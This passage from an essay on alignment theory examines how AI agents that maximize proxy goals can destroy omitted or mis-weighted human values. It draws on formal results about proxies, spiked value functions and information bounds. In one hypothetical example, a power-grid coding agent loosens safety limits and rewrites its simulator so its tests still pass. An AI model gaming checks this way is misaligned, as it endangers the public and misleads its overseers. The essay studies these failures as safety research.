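If the floor for beauty is −10 instead, the world can contain a great deal of ugliness. The robot ends with 4.32 of happiness and −10 of beauty, for a utility of about −5.7. Lowering beauty from 0 to −10 frees less than 1 of the 20 units of budget and adds only 0.07 of happiness, but the robot does it because the gain is positive and beauty isn't part of its target. The robot does harm whenever the floor is below 2 if the world starts at (3, 3), or below about −0.26 if it starts at (2, 2).

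So the damage from omitting a value depends on facts about the world that a list of human values doesn't contain, such as how far the omitted quantity can fall. The number of songbird species can't fall below zero, but an agent that doesn't count people's feelings has no reason to stop once people feel indifferent, and could push them far into suffering.

A quantity can fall below the lowest level anyone has seen. The Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of how well countries are doing, combines health, education and income, and needs a minimum value for each. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2019), the UN Development Programme explains that it set the minimum life expectancy at 20 years because a society where people typically die before they can have children would die out. It adds that life expectancy has dropped below 20 in exceptional crises such as the Rwandan genocide.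 Twenty years is a reasonable minimum for comparing countries that are trying to survive, but it wouldn't stop an optimizer that had no use for a society from pushing life expectancy lower.

### Balance in place of compactness

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If utility can never fall below zero, the set of feasible states with utility of at least zero includes every feasible state. The condition ignores the floors, so the robot can always make something smaller, which makes this set unbounded and therefore not compact. But a proxy can still fail when utility has such a limit. Neth replaces x + y with the bounded function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all the states in the same order. The robot still goes to the same lopsided state, and the person still prefers (3, 3).

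Neth proposes two conditions that avoid both problems. Minimal Balance requires that at least one omitted attribute be above its floor in every possible state with the highest true utility. By Theorem 1, the robot drives every omitted attribute to its floor, so it never reaches such a state. Neth motivates the condition by imagining the attributes as parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy represents only some of the parties, and a good settlement would give something to at least one of the others.

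Actual Balance is a stronger condition that compares the outcome with the present. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and that every possible state in which that attribute hits its floor is worse than the present one. If both are true, full optimization leaves people worse off than they started. In the happiness and beauty example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where optimization makes people worse off, and fails at (2, 2), where it doesn't. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, since the robot misses the best state wherever it starts.

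These conditions also require less of the utility function. Actual Balance depends only on how the person ranks states, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, so neither requires a scale on which one state can be twice as good as another.

The drawback of this generality is that a condition about rankings doesn't measure how large a loss is. With Neth's bounded function, the present state (3, 3) has a utility of about 0.998 and the robot's final state about 0.986. Actual Balance holds, but the person has lost only about 1%. If beauty can fall to −10, utility drops to 0.003. Both outcomes count as proxy failure, but only the second looks like the fragility of value. To measure the size of a loss, Neth has to bring back a numerical scale, and defines two kinds of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best possible state and the one the robot produces, which is the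 "cost of error" defined earlier in connection with Turner's account. Actual proxy loss is the gap between the present state and the one the robot produces. In the version with floors at zero and utility x + y, the ideal loss is about 2.4. The actual loss is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, starting from (2, 2).

The two losses can move in opposite directions as an agent becomes more capable. If the starting point is again (3, 3) with floors at zero, but the robot has a budget of 100 instead of 20, maximizing happiness alone produces 6.63 units of happiness and no beauty. That is better than the total of 6 the person has today. But the best possible total also rises to 11.3, so the robot forgoes 41% of the achievable value, compared with 36% under the smaller budget. Actual Balance held with the small budget and fails with the large one. It is a demanding condition for a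 very powerful AI because it implies that no amount of everything else could make up for losing the omitted attribute. But Yudkowsky's claim is mostly about ideal loss. He would consider a future ruined if it contained almost none of the value it could have had, even if it was slightly better than the present.

### Freezing or replacing the proxy

Given the proof of Theorem 1, an obvious fix is to forbid Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot from taking anything from the omitted attributes. If the robot has to keep these attributes at their current levels, and the proxy values the counted ones correctly given those levels, then every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In effect, this sets each omitted attribute's floor at its present level. A NeurIPS referee pointed out that the world changes by itself. If the height of a growing tree is an omitted attribute, the robot has to keep cutting the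 tree to hold its height constant. A rule that prevents only decreases would let the tree grow, but the robot would still have to monitor attributes that nobody managed to describe to it.

The other proposal is to replace the proxy regularly. The person picks the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a little more would help most. If the robot doesn't waste resources, improving these does real good as long as the world stays close to its current state. Once the world has moved further from that state, the person chooses again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that a combination of the two methods converges to the best possible state. The proxy then contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot shifts resources between these while holding all the others fixed.

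Both Neth and the referee object that choosing the right attributes requires knowing how sensitive each one is, including those that were too hard to measure. Someone who knew this could give the robot the true utility function. This seems right to me as a criticism of the full procedure, but the theorems still help show what causes the damage. The robot in them maximizes as hard as before and its target still omits most attributes, yet the outcome is good because the omitted attributes never get near their floors.

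### Ten attributes, added or multiplied

The argument so far doesn't settle how bad it is to lose one attribute. Consider an example with ten attributes, each with a floor of zero, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The squares represent the resources used, which works only for positive amounts, so the floors can't be lower here. The world begins in the best state, which has about 3.16 of each attribute. An agent then maximizes the attributes in its target and divides the resources equally among them.

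If value is the sum of the ten attributes, the best total is 31.6. An agent that counts only J of them ends up with 10/√J of each of those and a total of 10√J, so it keeps √(J/10) of the best total. A full maximizer that omits one attribute loses 5% of the value, one that omits five loses 29%, and one that omits nine loses 68%. The loss is also 29% in the original example, where two of four attributes are omitted, because it depends only on the fraction omitted. With a thousand attributes, omitting one would lose about 0.05%. If values add up like this, having more of them makes a single omission less harmful.

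Now let value be the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten amounts. The best state is the same as before. But if any amount is zero, the product is zero, so a full maximizer reduces value to zero whether it omits one attribute or nine.

The result changes again if the agent stops early. Suppose it quits when each omitted attribute has fallen to half its original level. With one attribute omitted, the other nine have each grown by about 4%, and the geometric mean is only about 3% lower than at the start. The losses in all the cases are as follows:

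| Attributes omitted | Sum, stopping at half | Sum, full pressure | Geometric mean, stopping at half | Geometric mean, full pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1% | 5% | 3% | 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 9% | 29% | 19% | 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 27% | 68% | 41% | 100% |

The way values combine is therefore a third possible cause of fragility, along with the number of omitted attributes and the optimization pressure, and it determines how much those two matter. When values add, the number of omitted attributes makes a large difference at either level of pressure, and omitting only one does little harm even under full pressure. When values multiply, full pressure is fatal whether one attribute is omitted or many, but the number matters a great deal if the agent stops early.

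Under the geometric mean, much of the value is lost only when an omitted attribute gets very close to zero. Cutting one such attribute to a tenth of its original level lowers the value by 17%, to a hundredth by 34%, and to a thousandth by 47%. The remaining 53% is lost between a thousandth and zero. So if something keeps the attribute from quite reaching zero, even a tiny remainder preserves a lot of value.

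These percentages depend on the scale used to measure value. The product of the ten amounts and its tenth root rank all states in the same order, but stopping at half reduces the product by 28% and the root by 3%. Only the total loss at zero is the same on both scales. Anyone who claims that a future would keep 97% of its value is therefore assuming a scale as well as a ranking.

The sum also gives small losses here partly because I made all ten attributes equally important and made each additional unit of an attribute use more of the budget. If one attribute instead counts nine times as much as each of the others, a maximizer that omits only that one loses 68%, the same as one that omits nine out of ten equal attributes. If the attributes are equally important but the budget limits the total of the amounts instead of the total of their squares, omitting some of them does not lower the sum,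 because every way of spending the budget gives the same sum, though the geometric mean still drops to zero.

In all these cases, the proxy omits some attributes. A proxy can also count every attribute but weigh them wrongly. Neth raises this possibility, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models it directly.

### Whether human values add or multiply

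Yudkowsky's premise that a future missing one value is worth almost nothing makes much more sense if values multiply than if they add. His examples suggest a mixture of the two, because he treats humor like one term in a sum and consciousness like a factor in a product.

Suppose a mixed rule in which one of the ten attributes, say consciousness, multiplies the sum of the other nine. With the same budget, a full maximizer that omits one of the nine loses about 6%, while one that omits consciousness loses everything. Under a rule like this, whether human values are fragile depends on which value is missing. This fits well with Grace's suspicion that Yudkowsky had picked unusually damaging omissions. It also fits the disagreement over boredom, since Yudkowsky treats novelty as a multiplier and people who would happily repeat the best experience forever don't.

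The designers of the Human Development Index faced the same choice. Until 2010 the index was an ordinary average of its three components. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the change to a geometric mean was meant to stop the index from treating the three as perfect substitutes, which would let enough income make up for any shortfall in health. UNDP explains that a poor result in one dimension now shows up directly in the total. A country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

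This is some evidence that people who think carefully about human welfare don't consider a simple sum adequate, but it is weaker evidence about extremes. UNDP set the minimum for education at zero because societies can subsist without formal schooling. A country at that minimum would get an overall score of zero however long and prosperous its people's lives were, yet hardly anyone would call those lives worthless. The formula is sensible for comparing real countries, but none of them is at zero, so it didn't need to be right about that case.

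Philosophers have argued about whether values can be added since at least 1903, when G. E. Moore warned that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) gives everyday examples, such as tasty ingredients that combine into a disgusting dish, or a knife and fork that are far more useful as a pair. It also discusses what Shelly Kagan called the additive fallacy, which is concluding that a factor makes little difference everywhere because it makes little difference in one pair of cases. We could easily make the same mistake about novelty. Most people would give up very little for slightly more of it this week, but that is almost no evidence about the value of a future with no novelty at all.

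Some philosophers doubt that whether values add is a real question. Immanuel Kant thought it good when a virtuous person is happy and bad when a vicious one is, so happiness seems to have no fixed value to add. Wolfgang Schwarz replies that we value people getting what they deserve, and that this value does add. He treats additivity as a rule for describing our ultimate values, so if the values on our list don't add, we should revise the list. Brown argues that additivity, when defined carefully enough to avoid double counting, places almost no limits on how good or bad whole situations can be.

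If they are right, we could rewrite the consciousness example as a sum by replacing "discovery", "friendship" and "pleasure" with "discovery that someone experiences", "friendship that someone experiences" and so on. The rewritten values might simply add. But the loss would be just as large, because an agent that omits consciousness would destroy every item on the list at once. The same omission can therefore be described as one missing factor in a product or many missing terms in a sum, so whether we blame the number of missing values or the way they combine depends partly on how we write the list.

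Rewriting the list doesn't change what the agent can do, though. It can still save resources by making discoveries without anyone to experience them, if that is possible. We have little experience judging such results because, in ordinary life, the things people value nearly always come together, at least in small amounts, so we have rarely had to decide what any of them would be worth alone.

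## Errors that remain when no value is left out

If someone wrote a complete list of human values, including consciousness, novelty and humor, the argument for fragility would lose its second premise, because the target would omit nothing. Cross and colleagues at Dovetail Research modeled agents in roughly this position and proved that a powerful enough maximizer can still cause a disaster. It may badly misjudge a few states of the world, or it may include everything people value but weight those values in the wrong proportions.

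### Optimization and catastrophe in the model

In the model, researchers train an agent, test it, and then deploy it. The function f gives the value humans assign to each state of the world, and g gives the value the agent assigns. The researchers can't make g identical to f, but they can guarantee that the two are similar in some specified way. This assumption is optimistic, since nobody can currently give such a guarantee for a real AI system.

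An optimizer, in this model, starts with a probability distribution p over states, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing. Every state has at least some chance of occurring. The optimizer then shifts probability towards states that the agent values, with a strength k. At k = 0 nothing changes. As k increases, the expected value of g never falls, and as k goes to infinity, practically all the probability moves to states whose g is as close as you like to the highest possible. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which for a finite number of states gives state x the probability

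p(x)e^(kg(x)) / Σ p(y)e^(kg(y)),

where the sum runs over all states y. It multiplies each state's original probability by e^(kg(x)) and then rescales everything so that the total is 1. If the agent scores one state 0.1 higher than another, the odds in favor of the better-scoring state rise by a factor of 2.7 at k = 10 and about 148 at k = 50. Other optimizers are more abrupt. One that jumps to a top-scoring state as soon as k is above zero also fits the definition.

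Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if expected human value falls to its minimum as k goes to infinity, for every optimizer and every starting distribution. (They also define a partial version, in which human value ends up at or below a chosen level η.) This is a strict definition. If the agent gives its top score to two states, one wonderful and one terrible, some optimizers will choose the wonderful one, so g is not catastrophic even though you wouldn't want to deploy that agent.

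### One wrong state at a railway junction

The simplest version of the model has a finite number of states, with values from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best outcome imaginable. The researchers can guarantee that f and g disagree on no more than a certain fraction of the states. If humans don't consider any state perfect and that fraction allows even one error, a catastrophic g can meet the guarantee. Suppose g assigns 1 to the state that humans consider worst and agrees with f on every other state. All the other states then score less than 1, so an agent that maximizes g chooses the worst one.

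In an example from Cross and colleagues, two trains are approaching a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Humans want both trains to go straight. If one train turns, it loses time, and if both turn, they crash. The agent values three of the four outcomes exactly as humans do. The table also shows the probability that a Boltzmann optimizer would give each outcome if all four were equally likely at the start.

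| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70% | 99.3% |

A real junction would hardly start with one chance in four of a crash. Suppose instead that the chance is one in a million, and that the other three outcomes are equally likely. Expected human value then rises from 0.67 to 0.90 as k goes from 0 to 50, so the agent seems to be doing an excellent job. By k = 200 a crash is almost certain and human value is below 0.001. The crash becomes as likely as the best outcome at about k = 127. If it had started out another million times rarer, this would happen at about k = 265, so an enormous reduction in the initial risk only doubles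 the strength at which the agent becomes dangerous. (The strength k doesn't measure effort, though. An agent that found outcomes by trying them at random would need a million times as many tries.)

With more switches, the guarantee becomes practically impossible to achieve. Twenty switches have over a million settings, and the researchers would have to get every setting right to rule out a catastrophic g.

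The result is milder when humans consider some states perfect, which matters for goals as undemanding as survival. In a world with 100 states, nine of them perfect, an agent might make only one mistake, valuing the worst state at 1. Ten states would then tie for its top score. Some optimizers would settle on a perfect one, so this agent isn't catastrophic in the strict sense. To be catastrophic, it would also have to misjudge all nine perfect states, making ten errors in total. The single error still does harm, however, because a Boltzmann optimizer that began with all 100 states equally likely would end up in the worst one 10% of the time.

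### A spike that nearly every test misses

Most of the quantities people care about vary continuously, so Cross and colleagues also consider a world described by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of all the atoms in a box. Both f and g are continuous, and each reaches both 0 and 1. The researchers choose a tolerance α and a probability β, and guarantee that in a randomly sampled state, f and g differ by more than α with probability below β. However small α and β are, and whatever f is, some catastrophic g meets this guarantee.

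The proof works by adding a spike. Suppose someone cares only about the fraction of a forest that is still standing, and values it in proportion, so that n = 1 and f(x) = x. Suppose also that g must stay within 0.02 of f in more than 99.9% of states. To build g, we first limit f to the range from 0.01 to 0.99, which changes no value by more than 0.01. Then, in the last 0.0003 before x = 0, we make g climb steeply until it reaches 1 at bare ground. A second spike, pointing down, gives g the required zero somewhere else. The two spikes together take up less than 0.1% of the possible states, so g meets the requirement. Yet bare ground is now the only state with a score of 1, so a maximizer of g will cut down every tree.

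Stricter tests can still miss the spikes if the spikes are thin enough. If they cover a millionth of all states, a check of 10,000 random states will miss them 99% of the time.

The researchers could deliberately include bare ground in their test. With enough weight on it, g can no longer be totally catastrophic, because it must assign bare ground about the same value as humans do. But the spike can move to a nearby state, such as a forest with 0.01% of its trees left, which is hardly better. Cross and colleagues note that even a test of only the worst state leaves proxies that push human value arbitrarily close to zero.

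This is probably the clearest evidence against blaming fragility on complexity alone. The forest owner has one simple value, and the agent leaves nothing out. The agent's proxy agrees with that value almost everywhere, yet maximizing it is disastrous. The theorem holds for one dimension as well as for a billion, so a catastrophic proxy can exist even when there are few values and the world is simple. The disaster does require a maximizer, because an agent that chose at random among states it considered fairly good would almost never land on the spike.

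### Everything counted in the wrong proportions

The spiked g is peculiar because it gives higher scores to more trees almost everywhere, then suddenly gives a high score to having none. A tradeoff proxy can't do this because it includes every attribute that humans value and always rises when any of them rises. But it may trade one attribute for another at different rates than humans would. Neth illustrated the idea with someone who knows that two things matter, but not how much each matters, and so adds them up without weights.

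That mistake is often harmless. In the earlier example with happiness x and beauty y, where 2^x + 2^y could be at most 20, suppose happiness actually counts twice as much as beauty. An agent that weighs them equally still achieves about 98% of the best possible value.

Cross and colleagues found how bad a tradeoff proxy could be in the worst case. Their answer depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where you can't get more of one attribute without giving up some of another. A maximizer with a tradeoff proxy always ends up on the frontier, because anywhere else it could still increase one attribute without reducing the others. But it may end up at any point on the frontier. If humans value some point there at η or less, there is a tradeoff proxy that brings human value down to η or less under every optimizer.

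One example is a restaurant run by an agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget, buying cheaper ingredients lets the agent serve more meals but makes customers less satisfied. At one extreme of this tradeoff, the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest. That outcome maximizes some function that increases with both meals and satisfaction.

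An agent that always wants more satisfaction can still choose a state with none. A rough way to build such an agent is to pick the point it should choose and penalize every other state by its largest shortfall from that point in any attribute. Since the point is on the frontier, every other possible state falls short of it in at least one attribute, so the agent chooses that point. The actual proof needs a more careful construction so that every attribute counts at every level.

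However, the theorem puts no limit on how wrong the proportions can be. An agent that values one satisfied customer as much as a billionth of a meal technically leaves nothing out. In the happiness and beauty example, with floors at zero, any agent that gives beauty less than one nineteenth of the weight of happiness chooses the same state as an agent that ignores beauty. Such a tradeoff proxy is, for practical purposes, a subset proxy. The theorem therefore shows that including every value isn't enough, but some of its worst cases are nearly the same as leaving a value out.

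The number of attributes matters more here than it did for spikes. With only one attribute, a tradeoff proxy can't go wrong, because more is always better and there is nothing to exchange. In the earlier setup, the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, and true value is the sum of the attributes themselves. The worst point on the frontier puts everything into a single attribute. This is as bad as leaving out all the others, so the loss is 68% with ten attributes, as before, and rises to 97% with a thousand.

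But that is the worst case. If the agent instead gives half of the attributes twice their proper weight and the other half half their proper weight, it loses 14%, whether there are ten attributes or a thousand. Having more attributes greatly increases the loss from the worst possible weights but not the loss from ordinary bad ones, at least when the values of the attributes are added together.

Total catastrophe, where human value falls to the lowest level of any possible state, is harder to reach with a tradeoff proxy. The restaurant that serves only terrible meals is bad, but it would be worse if it served fewer of them. A tradeoff proxy can reach the lowest level only if the worst state for humans is on the frontier, so that no other possible state is worse in some respects and better in none. Cross and colleagues draw a diamond-shaped set of possible states with such a point at one corner,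 but they don't consider that set very natural. They also don't consider it natural for every tradeoff proxy to be safe, which would happen, for instance, if a single state were the best in every respect.

If values multiply, partial catastrophe can come very close to total catastrophe. A restaurant owner who cares about meals times satisfaction gets nothing from a million meals that nobody enjoys. (A pure product falls just outside the theorem, because once satisfaction is zero, more meals make no difference to it.)

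### From possible to likely

These theorems all concern whether a catastrophic proxy exists, not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that, with a strict test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with humans. They still take the results as a reason to limit optimization pressure, for instance with quantilizers, instead of relying on training alone.

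To estimate the chance of catastrophe, you need a prior, here a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce. An obvious candidate is a prior that favors simple functions, since there is some evidence that trained networks favor them too. Such a prior depends on the choice of programming language if a function's simplicity is measured by the length of its shortest program. For example, a language could be designed so that every program outputs the same catastrophic function unless it begins with ten zeros. A random program in this language would produce that function more than 99.9% of the time, though the same function could be arbitrarily rare in another language.

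Philosophers know this problem from Solomonoff prediction, a theory of learning that gives simpler hypotheses higher initial probabilities. One response, as Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, is that different simplicity priors converge as data accumulates. This seems to help little here. A spike gets through the test because there is almost no data where it occurs, so two priors could agree about everything in the data and still disagree about the spike.

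In any ordinary language, a spiked function built from f takes a longer program than f, since it is f with an exception added. A preference for simplicity would therefore count against the spiked function, but it would also count against f. If human values need a very long description, many shorter functions might agree with them on nearly every state that anyone tests and go badly wrong elsewhere, and training might find one of those first. So complexity can make a disaster more likely, even though a disaster is possible without it.

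Experiments also provide some evidence about whether errors like these arise on their own. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on a very simple task, deciding which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point lies on. In 500 dimensions, one network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. But when the researchers moved points along the sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's error, they found mistakes close to ordinary points. The average distance to the nearest mistake they found on the inner sphere was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

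Nobody introduced these mistakes deliberately, so the spike in the proof may be less unusual than it looks. Gilmer and colleagues also started a simpler network at a perfect solution and kept training it. Its average performance improved, but mistakes reappeared because training rewarded only average performance, regardless of the worst case. However, the same kind of network reached a perfect solution when trained on 50 million examples, so the mistakes weren't inevitable.

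In these experiments, the search found no mistakes with fewer than 100 dimensions, though this doesn't prove that there were none. Gilmer and colleagues proved that any network that is wrong about a fixed share of the inner sphere has mistakes close to most points on it, and that the distance shrinks as the number of dimensions increases. If the network is wrong about 1% of the sphere, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.002 in a million.

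This result may not carry over well to realistic cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and says it probably doesn't explain by itself why image classifiers are so easy to fool. Real images may have much more structure than random points on a sphere. A misclassified point is also a milder problem than a spike in a value function. A maximizer goes wrong only if it scores a bad state above every good one, which is a more specific kind of error.

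Even if high dimensions make hidden errors more common, this doesn't show that human values are fragile because there are so many of them. The 500 dimensions describe the points the network has to judge, not the things someone cares about. The forest owner cares about only one thing, but an agent that looks at the forest through a camera has to judge images with millions of pixels. It could give a very high score to some strange image that contains no trees.

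### Limiting the largest error

A spiked proxy would fail a test that limited the size of every disagreement rather than how often large ones occur. The 2ε bound described earlier would limit the loss from any proxy that passed, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a similar bound for agents that act over many steps.

The limit has to be small compared with the range of the values. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that shrinking a reward function almost to nothing brings it very close to its own negative, which ranks everything in the opposite order. They therefore standardize two reward functions before measuring the distance between them, first removing differences that can't affect how the functions rank an agent's possible policies and then scaling both to the same size. When this distance is small,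 so is the largest loss that can result from optimizing one function in place of the other.

A safe condition therefore exists and can be stated in one line, but Cross and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce it. The largest error depends on all states at once, and a change to g in one tiny region can alter it drastically. If you check a billion states, you learn only about those states, unless you also know something about how g behaves between them.

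*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) provides independent support for this doubt. It shows that if a learning method knows only that some neural network of a given size computes the function it is learning, the number of examples it needs to guarantee accuracy on every possible input grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. In one of the paper's cases, with only 15 inputs and seven layers, keeping every error below about a thousandth would take more examples than there are atoms in the universe. Choosing the examples cleverly doesn't avoid this. A guarantee about the average error requires far fewer examples, since the number grows only polynomially with the dimensions.

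A network's largest error can be far greater than its average error, even in one dimension. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve. Its average error was about 0.003, but its largest was 0.19, almost 70 times as big.

Researchers could skip the test, let the agent optimize g, and judge the result by f. Skalse and colleagues mention this option for ordinary learning systems but object that it takes a lot of resources. The forest owner would learn of the spike only after the trees were gone, unless the agent could first show what outcome it was pursuing and someone could judge that outcome correctly.

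The impossibility results assume that the learner knows very little about the form of the function. Berner and colleagues note that some kinds of function are easy to determine everywhere. Two points fix a straight line, for example. If the researchers knew that the forest owner's values followed a straight line, and could build an agent whose values had to do the same, two accurate measurements would fix g for every possible forest and leave no room for a spike. Simple values are easier to protect in this sense, but only when people know the form of those values and can force the agent's values to share it.

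## How much information a safe goal needs as an agent grows more capable

Cross and colleagues proved that a disastrous proxy can pass a test, but not that training is likely to produce one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate the minimum information about human values that a goal has to contain. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with any goal that contains less will, on average, cause what they define as a catastrophe. The minimum is the product of two numbers, one that depends on how rare safe outcomes are and one that depends on how many safe outcomes the goal has to provide for.

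### A goal fixed in advance

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer assigns every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1 but can't convey all these values exactly, so the agent receives a proxy, such as a hand-written scoring rule or a neural network trained on people's choices. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected proxy score. Marklund and colleagues call such a goal consequentialist because it scores outcomes. Their theorems don't cover goals that score actions directly, for instance by how closely they imitate a human's.

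The designer chooses the proxy before the agent learns anything about its environment and never revises it, so the proxy has to work in whatever circumstances the agent finds.

Marklund and colleagues measure the proxy's content by its mutual information with the designer's true values, which is roughly the number of bits you learn about those values by seeing the proxy. If the designer sends a k-bit message and the agent builds the proxy from it, the proxy contains at most k bits about those values.

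### Why a random plan is safer than a random goal

A humanoid robot whose joints are controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. By contrast, a superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary goal, such as the score another untrained network gives its camera images, would do everything it could to make its cameras show the highest-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours.

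The model has a baseline for each robot. The contemporary value, which represents what people have before they deploy the AI, is the best that a policy can achieve on average if it reflects no information about the environment or the designer's values. The primordial value is the best that an agent can achieve on average by maximizing a goal unrelated to the designer's values. Marklund and colleagues are interested in cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. The uninformed policy does better in these cases because it is not capable enough to change much.

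They count performance as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold that lies between the two baselines. This definition is weaker than the usual meaning of the word, because if the threshold is the contemporary value, even an outcome slightly worse on average than the present counts as a catastrophe.

Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If it does nothing, the utility company keeps its existing grid, and if it makes random changes, the company's engineers will reject almost all of them. But suppose the agent is very capable, and its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The grid is now at risk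 of a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

### Counting the bits in a simple case

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the proof with a simplified world in which every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe and, independently, one in 1,000 is attainable. The designer wants the agent to reach a safe outcome at least half the time. (A random policy does so 90% of the time, say, so this is a modest demand.) The argument has five steps:

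1. Deal the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups, then draw one group and make only its members attainable. Each outcome still has one chance in 1,000 of being attainable, so this describes the same world.
2. The agent will choose the highest-scoring member of the group that was drawn. The designer doesn't know which group that will be, so the proxy has to settle 1,000 choices in advance, one for each group.
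3. With no information, each choice is safe one time in 1,000. Raising that chance to one half takes at least 4 bits about which members of the group are safe.
4. Knowing that one outcome is safe tells you nothing about any other, so information about one group is useless for the rest. The requirements add up to about 4,000 bits.
5. The designer can't save bits by concentrating on some groups and neglecting others. Each improvement in reliability costs more than the last, so the cheapest way to reach an average of one half is to give every group the same chance.

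A safe goal needs at least about 500 bytes of information, the length of a short email. A simple proxy that gives high scores to 700 safe outcomes and low scores to everything else takes about 1,000 bytes, only about twice the minimum. There is about a 50% chance that the agent can attain at least one of the 700.

Theorem 1 extends the result to values between −1 and 1 and to environments that involve chance. With U for the designer's values and T for the target, as before, it states that a goal can keep expected value at or above the threshold v only if

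I(U; T) ≥ (1/a) × D(v‖q).

I(U; T) is the mutual information. For each outcome, we take the probability that an agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and a is the highest such probability for any outcome. The number q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. The last factor is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

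D(v‖q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

When q is small, D is roughly v times the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The other factor, 1/a, is roughly the number of safe outcomes the goal has to provide for, since most will turn out to be unattainable. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan, in which you go down a list of acceptable outcomes until you reach one that is possible.

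The table shows the minimum for the simplified world, again with a threshold of one half.

| Share of outcomes that are safe | All outcomes attainable | 1 in 1,000 attainable | 1 in a billion attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 0.2 bits | 26 bytes | 26 megabytes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 bits | 500 bytes | 500 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 19 bits | 2.4 kilobytes | 2.4 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2^(8 trillion) | half a terabyte | 500 terabytes | 500 million terabytes |

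For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which could easily fill terabytes. But the theorem requires only enough information to find some safe outcome. If one record in a trillion were safe, 40 bits would identify one, however long the records were. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would make a safe goal impossibly long. Their estimate holds only if safe outcomes are as rare as in the last row.

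Good futures may be rare among all the possible arrangements of matter, much as English is rare among strings of letters. English carries about one bit of information per letter, so only around one in 2^7,400 random strings of 2,000 letters is plausible English, and the fraction is even smaller for longer strings. However, someone who has learned English doesn't need another 7,400 bits of instruction for each new page.

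### What capability changes

The formula has no term for optimization pressure; the theorem assumes that the agent maximizes its proxy exactly. Without that assumption, an agent may need no information, since acting at random would achieve the contemporary value. (Marklund and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently constrained agent can usually improve on the present with arbitrarily little information.) An agent also needs almost no information if safe outcomes are common, however hard it maximizes. In the first row of the table, a perfect maximizer that can attain any outcome needs a fifth of a bit.

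So the danger in this model requires both complexity and optimization pressure. They multiply only in the loose sense that removing either one removes the problem. The theorem literally multiplies the number of bits needed to find a safe outcome by the number of alternatives.

Greater capability can lower the minimum. If the agent in the simple case becomes powerful enough to attain one outcome in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the list of 700 safe outcomes works 99.9% of the time instead of 50%. An agent that could attain anything would need just one item on the list. But this assumes the list has no mistakes. If the proxy gives its highest score to a terrible outcome, like the bare ground in the forest example, a more powerful agent is more likely to be able to bring it about. The theorem gives the least information that the best possible proxy could contain, and an actual proxy may contain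 that much and still score outcomes badly.

### Whether one case tells you about another

The fourth step of the proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would give the agent no information about a blackout in the next town. In effect, Theorem 1 treats human values as a list of coin flips, one for each outcome, like the earlier example with no short description. The theorem assumes that values are extremely complex and shows what follows for a maximizer. It doesn't apply to the forest owner, who wants as many trees as possible, because those values fit on one line.

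The theorem also assumes that knowing the designer's values doesn't help predict what is attainable. This is doubtful, because people mostly want the sorts of things their world can supply. A designer who knew which safe outcomes were most likely to be attainable could write a shorter list.

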